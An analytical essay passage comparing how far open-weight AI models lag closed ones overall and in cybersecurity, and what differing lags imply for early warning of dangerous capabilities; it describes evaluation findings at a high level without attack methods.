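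Automated AI research might also arrive without much progress in other fields. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks AI could automate pretraining research, or at least model design and data selection, in two or three years. But Lambert expects this to make models cheaper and experiments easier without changing what kind of systems the models are, and leaves open whether AI will have any economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and programming. Patel and Lambert therefore agree fairly closely about AI research but disagree about how far the benefits of automating it will spread.

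### Do open models lag equally in every field?

Anyone can download the weights (parameters) of an open-weight model, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their leading models closed. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If a single capacity determined performance in every field, an open model would have the same capacity as some earlier closed model and should match it at programming, mathematics and hacking alike, so the lag should be the same in each. Different lags would mean that something specific to each field also matters.

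The published figures do differ:

| | Overall | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Raschka | Barry |
| Date | 3 December 2026 | October 2026 |
| Best open-weight model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 |
| Index | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index |
| Lag | 93 days | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks for the first publicly available closed model to match each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models on cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

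The lag may be twice as long in cybersecurity only because of when the lags were measured, so the difference isn't clear evidence against a single capacity. A lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days of its lag passed without any change in either model. Barry's analysis came out before that release, when the best open models had been available for some time.

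A fairer comparison uses the same index family and the same month. On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K3 had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, a closed model from March. If Kimi K3 was still the best open model overall in mid-October, the general lag was then about seven months, the same as in cybersecurity or slightly longer. Raschka's method gives a similar lag of about six months, counting the 95 days Kimi K3 was behind at its July release and the time from then to mid-October.

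An average over time doesn't solve the problem either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Epoch AI's average general gap as eight points, or about four months. That average includes periods just after open models came out, while the cybersecurity figure describes a single month.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make the overall lag look too short. Tuning may affect the cybersecurity index less because it includes tests from outside the general index, but some of its scores rest on only a few tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that every benchmark is "a product of a particular era", so one fixed set of tests can't compare models fairly across several years.

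The figures therefore provide no good evidence that open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Equal lags would not establish the strong version, however, because they would also appear if open developers trained for the same fields as closed ones a few months later. Defenders could also explain unequal lags by specialised training, which the strong version allows. A better test would compare the lags in fields where neither group had invested, using the same models on the same day.

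### Warning of dangerous abilities

Governments and AI companies want to know in advance when a model will be able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon. If the strong version is true, evaluators could estimate the general score at which a dangerous ability usually appears and prepare as models approach it, even if no developer had trained for that ability. In October the two leading models on the general index, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 169 overall and 171 in cybersecurity, so for these two models the general score was a good guide to cybersecurity ability.

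If the strong version is false, a model with an ordinary overall score could still be dangerous in one field. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at 165 points, and a model scores 160 overall with a standard deviation of 4 points across fields. The chance that it reaches 165 in a given field is about 11 percent. With ten dangerous fields that vary independently, the chance that it reaches 165 in at least one is 67 percent. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, that chance would be negligible. Evaluators can therefore take reassurance from the overall score only if they know how much the model's abilities vary across fields.

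The two versions also suggest different precautions. If dangerous abilities need their own training, developers could prevent some of them by leaving out the relevant material, and evaluators could get early warning by watching what developers train on. If one capacity produces them, a strong enough model might work out much of the missing material. In either case, facts that a model can't work out by reasoning would be worth withholding.

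A model that trails the leaders by half a year can already have a dangerous ability, and once its weights are public, its developer can't take them back. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired.

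After a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders may have a few months to prepare before an open model has it too. Under the strong version, one estimate of this lag would work for every ability. Otherwise, defenders need a separate estimate for each ability and also need to test for each one directly. Those tests would be partly redundant if the strong version is true, but defenders who relied only on a general score could miss a dangerous model if it is false.
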